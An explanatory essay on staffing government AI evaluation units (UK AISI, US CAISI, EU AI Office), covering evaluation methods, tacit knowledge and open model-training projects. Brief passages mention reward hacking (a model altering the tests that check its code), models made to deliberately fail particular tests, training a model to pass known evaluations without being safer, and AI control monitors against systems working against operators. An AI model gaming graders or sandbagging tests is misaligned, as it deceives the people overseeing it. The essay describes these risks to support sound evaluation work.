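# Training and keeping government AI evaluators without rotating them through AI companies

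## What government AI evaluators do and who employs them

A government AI evaluator is a technical specialist who tests AI models for a government, looking for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and unwanted behaviour. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Only a few firms train these, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments began hiring evaluators in 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each founded an institute to evaluate AI models. The European Union followed in 2024 with an office that also enforces the EU's AI Act.

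All three bodies are small, and most of the people who know how to train a frontier model work for the companies being evaluated. Other regulators, such as those in banking and nuclear power, have faced a similar problem, and their staff have often moved between the agency and the industry. Whether AI evaluation could work without such moves depends largely on what the job involves.

### One evaluation from start to finish

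The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, described its method in some detail in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The paper dates from the institute's first year, so some specifics will have changed, but it shows the order of the work and which steps require difficult judgements.

Suppose a company is a few weeks from releasing a model, and the government wants to know whether the model could help an inexperienced criminal break into a corporate network. Well before testing the model, the evaluators write a risk model, which describes how a capability, such as finding flaws in software, could lead to real harm. From it they try to derive a capability threshold, a level of ability that should trigger some action. Then they design tasks to match. If the concern is novices, the prompts should sound like a novice's, and AISI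 suggests taking them from recordings of novices using AI. Poorly chosen tasks can make the model look safer than it is. AISI found that performance varies greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the rest.

AISI also drafts its report in advance, because a model's release may be days away when the team gets access. By then, the team has written up the methods, the scoring rules and the kind of headline claims it expects to make, and senior staff have reviewed them. Only the final prompts and settings stay open, because they depend on how the model behaves.

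AISI asks companies for access to two versions of a model, the one they plan to release and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also asks to be able to switch off the surrounding safeguards and to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. An evaluator with only the release version may mistake a refusal for an inability. For example, the evaluator may record a failure when the model refuses to write attack code, though a criminal who later finds a way around the refusal could get that code. Sometimes the final model is not ready in time, and AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" that resembles it. It is an open question how close the resemblance has to be, and if the final model is more capable than the proxy, the results will understate the risk.

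The testing itself runs in tiers:

- Tier 1 is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The model answers question sets and works through tasks as an agent, for example by hunting for a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target computer system.
- Tier 2 takes one to two weeks. Staff tailor their methods to the model, devise new attacks on its safeguards and read through individual successes and failures. Some outside experts may probe it too.
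- Tier 3 can take several weeks. It brings in full expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful help out of the model, and sometimes "uplift" studies, which measure whether people do a task better with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search.

When a result in one tier is concerning or surprising, evaluators run the next tier of tests. This saves time but relies heavily on the cheapest tests, which AISI rates as low in accuracy. If Tier 1 misses a capability, evaluators don't run the later tests that would have found it.

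Elicitation, the effort to get the model to perform at its best, takes more skill than any other step. A model's score depends on the wording of the prompt, on settings such as the randomness of its answers, and on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools, retry after errors and work through long tasks. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. Evaluators can also overestimate a model, mainly by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. There is no comparably simple way to guard against stopping elicitation too soon. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could achieve. It also worried that someone might manipulate a model to deliberately fail particular tests.

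Evaluators then have to decide what the scores mean. A second AI model marks most of the open-ended answers against a rubric written by domain experts, with human marking as a check. If the rubric omits a workable route to the goal, a dangerous answer that uses that route is marked wrong. Evaluators also have to compare the model with the right group of people. A model that is less capable than a professional hacker may still greatly help a beginner, so comparing it only with professionals can understate the danger.

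Evaluators report their findings to the company and to government. They tell the company which attacks got through its safeguards and which harmful requests the model complied with, ideally early enough for it to fix problems before release. AISI withholds part of its method from the company so that the tests stay useful. Within government, evaluators turn the results into advice, and AISI's *Careers* page lists work with the Prime Minister's AI Advisor among the attractions of the job. A minister will want to know whether the model is safe, but AISI's position in its first year was that the science was too young for anyone to certify that. The evaluator has to explain that "we found no dangerous capability" reflects how they searched as well as what the model can do.

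Nearly all these mistakes make a model seem less dangerous than it is, so a hurried or inexperienced team will tend to understate the danger and may have no way of noticing.

### Three employers

AISI is a research institution inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and it tests models before release because companies agree to let it. In mid-2026 its website reported over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It gave no total headcount, so the technical share of its workforce is unclear. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put the US centre's annual budget of $10 million at about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI.

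The US centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it (House Science Committee, 2026) and made it the industry's main government contact for AI testing and research. It changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the documents use the older acronym.

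As of June 2026, CAISI had no basis in statute. That month the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right number.

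CAISI also cannot make companies cooperate, and its testing relies on voluntary agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the centre has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. It cites CAISI's peripheral role in the administration's decisions to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If that is right, better staffing alone would not have given CAISI's evaluators a larger role in those decisions.

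Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the explanatory statement that Congress attached to its 2026 spending bill, which includes "up to" $10 million for work through CAISI and "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement across NIST. Some reports cite $10 million as CAISI's 2026 budget and others cite $55 million, but the larger figure covers AI work across the whole agency.

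The administration's request for 2027 fits this reading. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, reports a proposed increase of $16.053 million that would bring CAISI to $27 million. That implies a starting point of $10.947 million, which is exactly $10 million plus the $0.947 million in routine adjustments the paper lists for NIST's AI budget. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year, though he called that insufficient and suggested $100 million, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told him in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported.

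CAISI's headcount is harder to establish. The 2027 request includes 34 new posts for AI work at NIST but does not give CAISI's current staff numbers. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (February 2025) cited sources who said that every employee of what was then an institute had technical expertise. The centre has lost people since.

The European AI Office is a directorate of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) sets out its powers article by article. A company must notify the office when it expects a model in training to cross the Act's threshold for "systemic risk". The office can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to correct a breach, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. Companies do not need the office's approval to release a model,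 so its evaluators may be examining one that is already in use.

The AI Office had 125 staff in November 2025, according to the Commission web page cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, against a target of 140. Its budget is part of the Commission's. The office is much larger than CAISI, but its staff include lawyers, economists and policy analysts, and they are spread across six units, one of which works on "AI for Societal Good". Two units, AI Safety and AI Regulation and Compliance, are mainly responsible for enforcement against model providers. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Act's code of practice for these models wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. For comparison, METR, a private organisation that tests almost exclusively for the risks of AI agents acting on their own, has 30 staff.

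The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes about 40 more contract posts expected over 2027, if funding comes through, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The technology specialists would build and run evaluations. The call's requirements include knowledge of large-scale pre-training and post-training, the two main stages in making a model. Few people have done either for frontier models outside an AI company.

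### The dilemma, and three tests

The obvious remedy is to hire from the companies. This creates what is usually called a revolving door, in which staff move in either direction between a regulator and the firms it oversees. The usual fear is that this leads to regulatory capture, where the regulator's decisions come to favour those firms' interests. AISI and CAISI are not regulators, strictly speaking, but their findings can be biased in the same way.

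One argument for hiring evaluators from AI companies is their skill at elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Someone who has spent years doing this with frontier models will probably find capabilities that a newcomer misses, and will know what to ask the company's engineers. Most people with this experience work at the companies, so hiring them brings the knowledge into government quickly. AISI advertises that it has hired such people.

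But moving staff between AI companies and government also creates several problems. An evaluator who used to work at a company, or hopes to, may give it the benefit of the doubt, even without deliberately doing it a favour. Evaluators often have to decide when to stop testing, and an outsider couldn't tell if one had stopped searching for a capability a day early.

Tests can also leak, so AISI uses code names for companies and exercises, restricts each project to a named list of people, and wants guarantees that companies will not log its queries. An evaluator who moves to a company still remembers the tests. The company could then train its next model to refuse or fail those particular tasks, and the model would pass the evaluation without being any safer.

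Evaluators also leave. AI companies would like to hire the people a government recruits from industry or trains to an industry standard. If those people leave after a year or two, the government has paid to train them and has to start again.

Closing the door altogether would deal with much of this, at the risk of leaving governments with evaluators who are independent and cannot do the job. In between lie many possible arrangements, from higher pay to fellowships to temporary postings, and three questions apply to each of them:

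1. Does it bring in knowledge that evaluators need and that government lacks?
2. Does it keep that knowledge in government after particular people leave?
3. Does it preserve evaluators' independence from the companies whose models they test?

A staffing arrangement can easily meet one requirement and fail another. For example, a senior engineer on a one-year posting from an AI company brings a lot of expertise, but spends the year evaluating their own employer or its rivals and then goes back.

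## What an evaluator needs to know about training a frontier model

The case for hiring evaluators from AI companies depends on the assumption that people learn something there that they could not learn from papers, courses or the released models. This is usually called tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the 1950s and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not explain how.

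Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition covers both skills that engineers cannot put into words and skills that they have never had a reason to put into words. A government could ask engineers to write a manual for the second kind.

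### What it took to copy lasers and bombs

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Journals had been describing the laser for a year. Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had got it working.

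Apart from the inventors, every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Collins mapped the twelve main transfers of information among the British and North American laboratories. Eight relied on visits and telephone calls, often with more of both after a first attempt failed. In the other four, someone moved for a longer period, on a fellowship, a student placement or a period of work. But the informant had to have built the laser. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one were unsuccessful.

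Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins gives an example of what the papers left out. A physicist working from the circuit diagram would put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make its lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. A physicist who had visited another laboratory would know to build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Often the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. But an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

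Distance and mistrust can make this much slower. Western laboratories first managed to repeat a set of Russian measurements on sapphire crystals in 1999, about 20 years after the originals. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the Western laboratories.

Nuclear weapons are closer to frontier AI in scale and secrecy. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reports on interviews that MacKenzie and Spinardi held with American weapons designers. Even with computer programs of up to a million lines and decades of test results, the designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosive yield came within 25 percent of it. They compensated with judgement, a feel for which parts of a program to trust. They said a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful.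 One designer had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook and failed because it was "too dynamic".

The history of the atomic bomb's spread doesn't fully support either side of the argument about hiring insiders. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but nobody on its team had worked on the American project. It took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original took. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and it took five years. Shortages of money and fissile material explain some of this, but Britain's former insiders had hoped to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work" and mostly could not. Many of the problems were in manufacture. For example, the British never found a way to stop their explosive charges from shrinking unevenly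 in the mould, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

MacKenzie is careful about how much this proves. The designers had a reason to stress judgement, since the need for it was an argument against a ban on nuclear testing, and the time countries spent producing plutonium and uranium makes it hard to compare how long the design took. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a counter-example, an experiment in which the Livermore weapons laboratory gave three young physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons only unclassified material and asked them for a credible design. They produced one on paper, but never had to build it.

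A lack of tacit knowledge slows newcomers down a great deal, but a determined group can rebuild that knowledge by doing the work themselves. An evaluation unit can do this for elicitation, because its staff work with the finished models every day, but not for frontier training, where a single run can cost more than the unit's annual budget.

### Understanding a field without being able to practise it

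Unlike the laser physicists, evaluators do not have to build the thing they judge. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as carrying out a large training run. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss and judge that work fluently without being able to do it. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) argues that people acquire interactional expertise through long immersion in practitioners' talk. Reading isn't enough, and the paper warns that a clear explanation of a science can leave readers feeling that they understand it when they don't.

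Their test is a version of the imitation game, the forerunner of the Turing test. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes how a judge asks open-ended questions of a full expert and someone with only interactional expertise, then tries to tell them apart. In the best-known experiment, judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people who see colour. Collins explained that colour-blind people have spent their whole lives immersed in the language of those who see colour.

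Collins was also a subject himself, and in the mid-2000s, after nearly a decade of close fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists, he passed as one of them. It helped that the rules excluded mathematical and personal questions, and that the organisers edited the answers to remove giveaways of style. *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a more demanding repeat, in which he again did well. A physicist set eight technical questions, and the comparison groups were gravitational-wave physicists, other physicists and sociologists.

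An argument from 2000 is more useful for thinking about evaluators. Barry Barish, the director of the American gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, was about to scale up from a prototype with 40-metre arms to detectors with 4-kilometre arms. He told Collins that the prototype had already brought the noise down to the required level, so the longer arms would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a way of getting more light into the machine that the full-size detectors would need. It had not, and Collins asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, but he thought any such noise would be a technical nuisance, not a fundamental obstacle.

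Although Collins had never built a detector, he found an untested assumption in an expert's argument for scaling up, drawing on the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist. But when he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he ended up in a heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans call the attempt futile.

Researchers disagree about how far interactional expertise can go. Collins and Evans suggest that someone who has only talked with practitioners could in principle become as fluent as the practitioners themselves, but they call this a bold conjecture and admit it is hard to test. The critic Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with more exposure to the practical work tend to understand it better. Collins and Evans reply that such people also hear more of the talk, so the finding does not show whether the exposure or the talk made the difference.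 They continue the exchange in *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016). An agency choosing evaluators doesn't need to settle the dispute, since on either view someone who has only read about training is poorly prepared.

### What people learn by training models

Pre-training and post-training a frontier model takes several separate skills, and each is a mixture of published methods, company secrets and tacit judgement.

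During pre-training, engineers watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. It should fall fairly smoothly, but sometimes it jumps. The cause might be a faulty chip, a setting that makes the model change too fast at each step, or an unlucky combination of data and timing. Someone has to diagnose the problem and decide whether to wait, go back or change the settings while thousands of expensive chips are running. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model describes one remedy, which was to go back about 100 steps and skip a few hundred batches of data. This worked, although the engineers had no full explanation for the jumps. The skipped data caused no trouble when they fed it to the model from a different starting point.

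Choosing a data mixture means deciding how much of the training text should be code, mathematics, web pages and so on, and in what order to train on it. The general methods are public. A company's recipe is usually secret, but it could be written down in a spreadsheet. The tacit part is knowing which improvements in a small experiment are likely to also appear in a large one.

Engineers also try to predict a large model's performance from small runs. They use "scaling laws", and researchers at DeepMind published a well-known form in 2022:

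*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the amount of training text. The other terms are constants that engineers estimate by fitting the curve to small runs. One of them, *E*, is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The equation is public, but companies usually keep their own constants private. Engineers need experience to decide which small runs to include in the fit, and whether a large run that misses the curve has a bug. Loss does not directly measure whether a model can find flaws in software, so evaluators should be wary of a company that relies on the curve alone to rule out a dangerous capability.

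In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. A model may learn to raise its score without becoming more skilled by exploiting a loophole in the grader, for example by altering the tests meant to check its code. Evaluators need practice to notice early that a score is rising for the wrong reason, and much of that practice is reading what the model did. Companies such as DeepSeek have published their training methods in some detail, but most companies keep their tasks and graders private.

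Evaluators draw on all of this to recognise when poor elicitation has caused a weak result. A model may fail a hacking task because it cannot do it, or because the scaffolding cut off output it needed to read. MacKenzie's weapons designers had a similar difficulty. Nuclear tests mostly gave them the sum of everything that had happened in a very short time, so several models of the explosion could explain the same result. Evaluators at least have a record of each step the AI model took, but they still need some idea of what a model of that kind should manage before they will suspect a low score.

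### Secrecy and tacitness need different remedies

A data recipe is secret but easy to write down, so a government can get it through an agreement or a legal demand like those the EU's AI Office can make. Hiring a former employee is a poor way to get it, since they will normally still be bound by confidentiality. But hiring one is a better way to get tacit knowledge than demanding documents. A demand might produce thousands of pages of training logs that nobody in the agency can interpret, while a former employee can interpret them and may be able to do so without breaching confidentiality.

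The laser builders faced both obstacles. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that its authors have done something but is never enough for anyone else to do it. No laboratory refused a visit outright, but some showed only part of their equipment, and others answered every question without volunteering anything. One physicist described telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Withholding information this way works only against visitors who don't know what to ask. Collins got physicists to admit to it only by asking detailed technical questions, so an evaluator's expertise also gives some protection against secrecy.

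Collins also had the advantage of not being a competitor, which is presumably why one laboratory let him see apparatus that it had kept from a visiting scientist. Government evaluators aren't competitors either, and they can offer something in return by reporting weaknesses in a company's safeguards. But their findings could delay a release, which gives the company a reason for caution that the laser physicists did not have.

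### Which evaluation tasks need which expertise

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that asking a model basic biology questions takes much less technical skill than eliciting dangerous capabilities with sophisticated methods. The table extends this comparison to five tasks. Its ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, because nobody appears to have measured how evaluators with different backgrounds perform.

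| Task | Expertise needed | Value of past work at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Running a known test | Software engineering and statistics | Low |
| Eliciting full capability | Contributory expertise in elicitation | High at first, falling as the unit gains practice |
| Testing safeguards | Contributory expertise in attacking models, plus knowledge of the threat | Moderate |
| Judging a company's safety argument | Strong interactional expertise in training, with some contributory experts to consult | High |
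| Detecting omissions in an account of training | The same, and recent | Very high |

Evaluators do elicitation themselves, so they need more than the ability to discuss it fluently. Some elicitation methods are also specific to each model, and Thurnherr and colleagues point out that developing them can require as much access to the model as running the evaluation does. A unit without that access cannot build the skill, even if it hires well.

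Outsiders can learn safeguard testing more quickly because the feedback is clear. An attack either gets the harmful answer out of the model or it doesn't. For this work, knowledge of the threat may matter more than knowledge of training. Some of what is known about biological and nuclear threats is classified, which gives government staff an advantage over most company staff.

A company's safety argument is harder to judge. Suppose a company argues that a model is safe because an earlier version passed its tests and the model has had only a little reinforcement learning since. An evaluator has to know whether that amount of training could bring out a new capability. Collins's question to Barish was of this kind, which suggests that interactional expertise can be enough to find the weak assumption. Deciding how much the weakness matters may take more than interactional expertise. In the late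 1980s, production plants sent the Livermore laboratory about 150 to 200 requests per weapon system each month about parts with small defects such as scratches, and the designers decided whether a defect mattered.

Omissions are the hardest to spot because nothing in the text points to them. A company might describe its coding tasks in detail without mentioning that some of them closely resembled the government's own tests. Someone who has recently worked on reinforcement learning would expect the company to explain how it checked for overlap, and would notice if it didn't.

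### Whether evaluators must have worked at an AI company

Put as an argument, the claim has five premises:

1. Evaluators need know-how about training frontier models.
2. They cannot get it from documents.
3. They can get it only by doing the work alongside people who already know how.
4. Only AI companies do that work.
5. Once people have the know-how, they keep it.

Evaluators need practical knowledge of training mainly for the last two tasks in the table, and to some extent for elicitation. Some members of a team need this knowledge, but not necessarily all of them. A unit made up entirely of former company engineers might have too few people who understand biology or how to break into computer networks.

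The claim that documents are not enough is also largely true, but it becomes less true over time. MacKenzie observes that the boundary between what documents can and can't teach moves as people systematise a skill and build it into machines that others can buy. The first bomb designers did calculations by hand that later teams could leave to a computer. Similarly, free software now handles parts of model training that engineers once had to work out for themselves.

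The claim that people must do the work alongside experts is much weaker. Eight of the twelve laser transfers needed only visits and calls, and Collins, a sociologist, learned to question gravitational-wave physicists without doing physics. But the laser builders were already skilled, and they went home and built their own lasers, whereas evaluators cannot build their own frontier model. Collins took most of a decade, longer than any evaluation unit can wait. A researcher who already trains small models would probably need far less time, because they start much closer to frontier training than Collins did to gravitational-wave physics.

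Geoffrey Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) argues that only a limited part of safety research goes most smoothly inside an AI company, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or full access to the inner workings of the most capable models. When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, where he became chief scientist, he thought most of the safety research he would have wanted to do fitted better inside a company, because of its scale and deeper access to frontier models. He now calls this "a bad take". He thinks people at AI companies easily come to see the research that suits companies as the important research, partly through groupthink, and so pursue a narrow range of strategies.

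AI control is the study of how to prevent harm from an AI system that may be working against its operators. When AISI began researching it, no company had such protections in place, so a past job at a company could not have taught its researchers how real ones behaved. Instead, the researchers invented defences and then attacked them.

Irving's view deserves some weight because it goes against what he used to believe, but it is limited evidence. He was recruiting for AISI when he wrote it, and was about to start an independent research organisation. He was also writing about safety research in general, and much of what evaluators do is different. Because he had worked at DeepMind, his success at AISI is weak evidence of how well someone without that background would do. His two exceptions are also a problem for evaluators, because a company's safety argument is likely to depend partly on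 reinforcement learning at full scale, where outsiders have the least experience.

### How quickly the know-how ages

The premise that people keep what they learned is the least plausible of the five. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024, and companies have since put much more of their effort into reinforcement learning. An engineer who left an AI company that summer would still know how to read a loss curve, but might never have seen a large reinforcement learning run go wrong. AI control has changed as quickly. According to *Reflections on AISI*, OpenAI and Anthropic have now deployed monitors of the kind AISI once had to simulate, and anyone who left either company before then has no experience of running them.

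Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise, the command of a field's language, also atrophies or becomes distorted without regular contact with people who do the work, though they say the idea still needs testing. If they are right, a former company engineer and an evaluator who learned by talking to engineers are in much the same position after a few years in government. Both need regular conversation with people who are training models now.

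Some know-how lasts longer than this, such as experimental design and the habit of distrusting a surprisingly low score, because it does not depend much on the current training method. A unit's members can also pass on what they know if they work beside newcomers before leaving. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models how novices pick up tacit skills from the expert they work for. In the model, automating entry-level tasks raises output at once but can slow later growth, because the best experts may then take on fewer novices. The model is theoretical and does not address AI evaluation specifically. However, evaluation units have already automated their quickest tests, and reading through failed runs beside a senior colleague is one way a junior evaluator could learn to recognise poor elicitation.

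## Learning model training without a job at an AI company

Evaluators who have never worked at an AI company can train models, though only small ones. Pre-training a model with seven billion parameters (its adjustable values) costs tens of thousands of dollars in computing, which even CAISI could afford. Universities and non-profit groups publish detailed records of much larger runs. Evaluators can also learn from experienced colleagues, joint tests and courses. Reinforcement learning at frontier scale is the hardest thing to learn in any of these ways.

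### Training models with a partner

The best-documented case is a project by AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether a developer could keep dangerous biology out of a model by removing it from the training text. Developers usually add safeguards after pre-training, and anyone with a copy of the model can remove most of them with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. A model never trained on the dangerous material might be harder to misuse.

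The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched the text for 6,178 technical terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods, and flagged any document that contained at least two. The strict filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. A milder version ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed.

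The team then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology related to bioweapons, leaving out questions that a model could answer from clues in the wording. The unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%, where guessing would give 25%. General knowledge hardly changed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing biology, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, for example from a search tool.

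Working on this project is useful preparation for judging a company's safety argument. If a company claims its model is safe because it filtered the training data, an evaluator who had worked on the project would know to ask whether the model can search the web and whether the test questions could be answered by guessing.

It is less clear that the project taught AISI how to pre-train a model. EleutherAI's Kyle O'Brien led the pre-training and the filtering, while AISI's Stephen Casper led the attacks on the models and the comparison with other safeguards. Four more AISI researchers gave technical, logistical and writing support. Each organisation mostly did what it was already good at, which made sense for writing a paper but meant they taught each other less than they could have. A unit that wanted to learn pre-training could put one of its own staff in charge of a training run and have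 the partner check their work.

The cost is modest. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pre-training. One run used 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about five days, a total of 15,632 chip-hours, or about $39,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. At that price, a unit could let trainees spoil a run on purpose, for example by corrupting some of the data, and have their colleagues work out what went wrong. But the models were too weak to compete with other open models of their size, and the team left out the later stages of training that turn a model into a chatbot or an agent.

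### Studying open training records

In 2022, Meta released the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. Companies' published reports on models usually describe what worked, but in the logbook the engineers noted what broke and what they tried. Over about two months on 992 chips, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. When the loss shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and made it change more slowly at each step. Readers can follow these decisions as they were made, before the engineers knew whether they would work. The logbook's main drawback is that it predates large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks.

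Newer projects share more. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies) of its OLMo models. Marin, an "open lab" that began at Stanford, also publishes its experiments, settings and training logs (Kilaru and Hall, *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, 2025). It opens a public page for each experiment, reports its mistakes, and invites outsiders to run their own experiments. An evaluator could therefore get feedback from people who train models, which they couldn't get from reading a logbook. Training a model need not take a large team, either. In *Training Marin 32B* (Google, 2025), the Marin team reports that one person kept its 32-billion-parameter run going on most days.

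Records of experiments matter because final training runs are a small part of the work. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. Much of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Even complete logs of the final runs would omit most of the decisions about what to try.

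The largest of these projects produced the Apertus models. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built them with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which supported the work with a grant, according to the first technical report, *Apertus* (2025). The centre's engineers describe their work in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). The main run, for a model with 70 billion parameters, took about three months and over 6 million chip-hours, using up to 4,096 chips at once. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost at least $15 million, which is more than CAISI's annual budget and nearly a fifth of AISI's.

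Most of the problems had little to do with machine learning. Training speed varied unpredictably, which the engineers traced mainly to the network and to storage slowed by other users' programs. A fault in Nvidia's software crashed some jobs as they started. It was hard to reproduce in tests and became more likely as the number of chips grew. Other faults did affect the model. A bug in the training software delayed part of the calculation used to update the model. This made large runs unstable late in training, which an engineer who saw only the loss curve might have blamed on the data.

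Evaluators rarely need to repair a storage system, so they can skip much of this. The general lesson that a strange result may come from the systems around a model also applies to elicitation scaffolding.

Evaluators could also use open projects to practise judging how much a late stage of training has changed a model, which they have to do whenever a company relies on tests of an earlier version. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the release of a separate copy of the model after each main stage of later training, including reinforcement learning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a smaller model. A trainee could test the copy from before reinforcement learning, predict how the next copy will score, and then test that copy to check the prediction.

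Even fully open records have gaps. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scores what 41 model releases disclosed about pre-training. All 14 of the fully open releases published their training code and enough to reproduce their data, but only three of them met the standard for describing how much of the text came from each subject area. None of the 41 met the standard for reporting overlap between training data and test questions. An evaluator should still ask a company about overlap, but should be slow to treat silence as a sign of wrongdoing, since nearly everyone is silent about it.

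Some of these projects also depend on industry. Google provided chips and software for Marin, and Nvidia and the computer maker HPE helped fix the Swiss machine. Governments test Google's models, so an evaluator who trained with Marin would have some ties to a company being tested, though much weaker ties than a former employee would have.

### How far the open runs are from the frontier

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The usual estimate is

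*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is the total, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more. (O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 in place of 6, mainly because they saved memory by doing some calculations twice.)

The first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Version 1.5 added 2 trillion tokens, which brings the total to about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is probably the most compute any public institution has used to train a fully open model.

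Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. Companies seldom publish such figures, so there may well have been larger runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a frontier model from mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Times smaller than Grok 4 | Times smaller than a mid-2026 model on trend |
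|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, one model | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 | 80,000 |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 70 | 350 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | – | 5 |

At fivefold growth a year, a 350-fold gap is about three and a half years of growth, so the Swiss engineers were working at roughly the scale the frontier had reached in late 2022 or early 2023. The gap for *Deep Ignorance* is far larger. The biggest known data centre has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s and could finish one of those five-day runs in under 40 seconds if the work could be divided perfectly.

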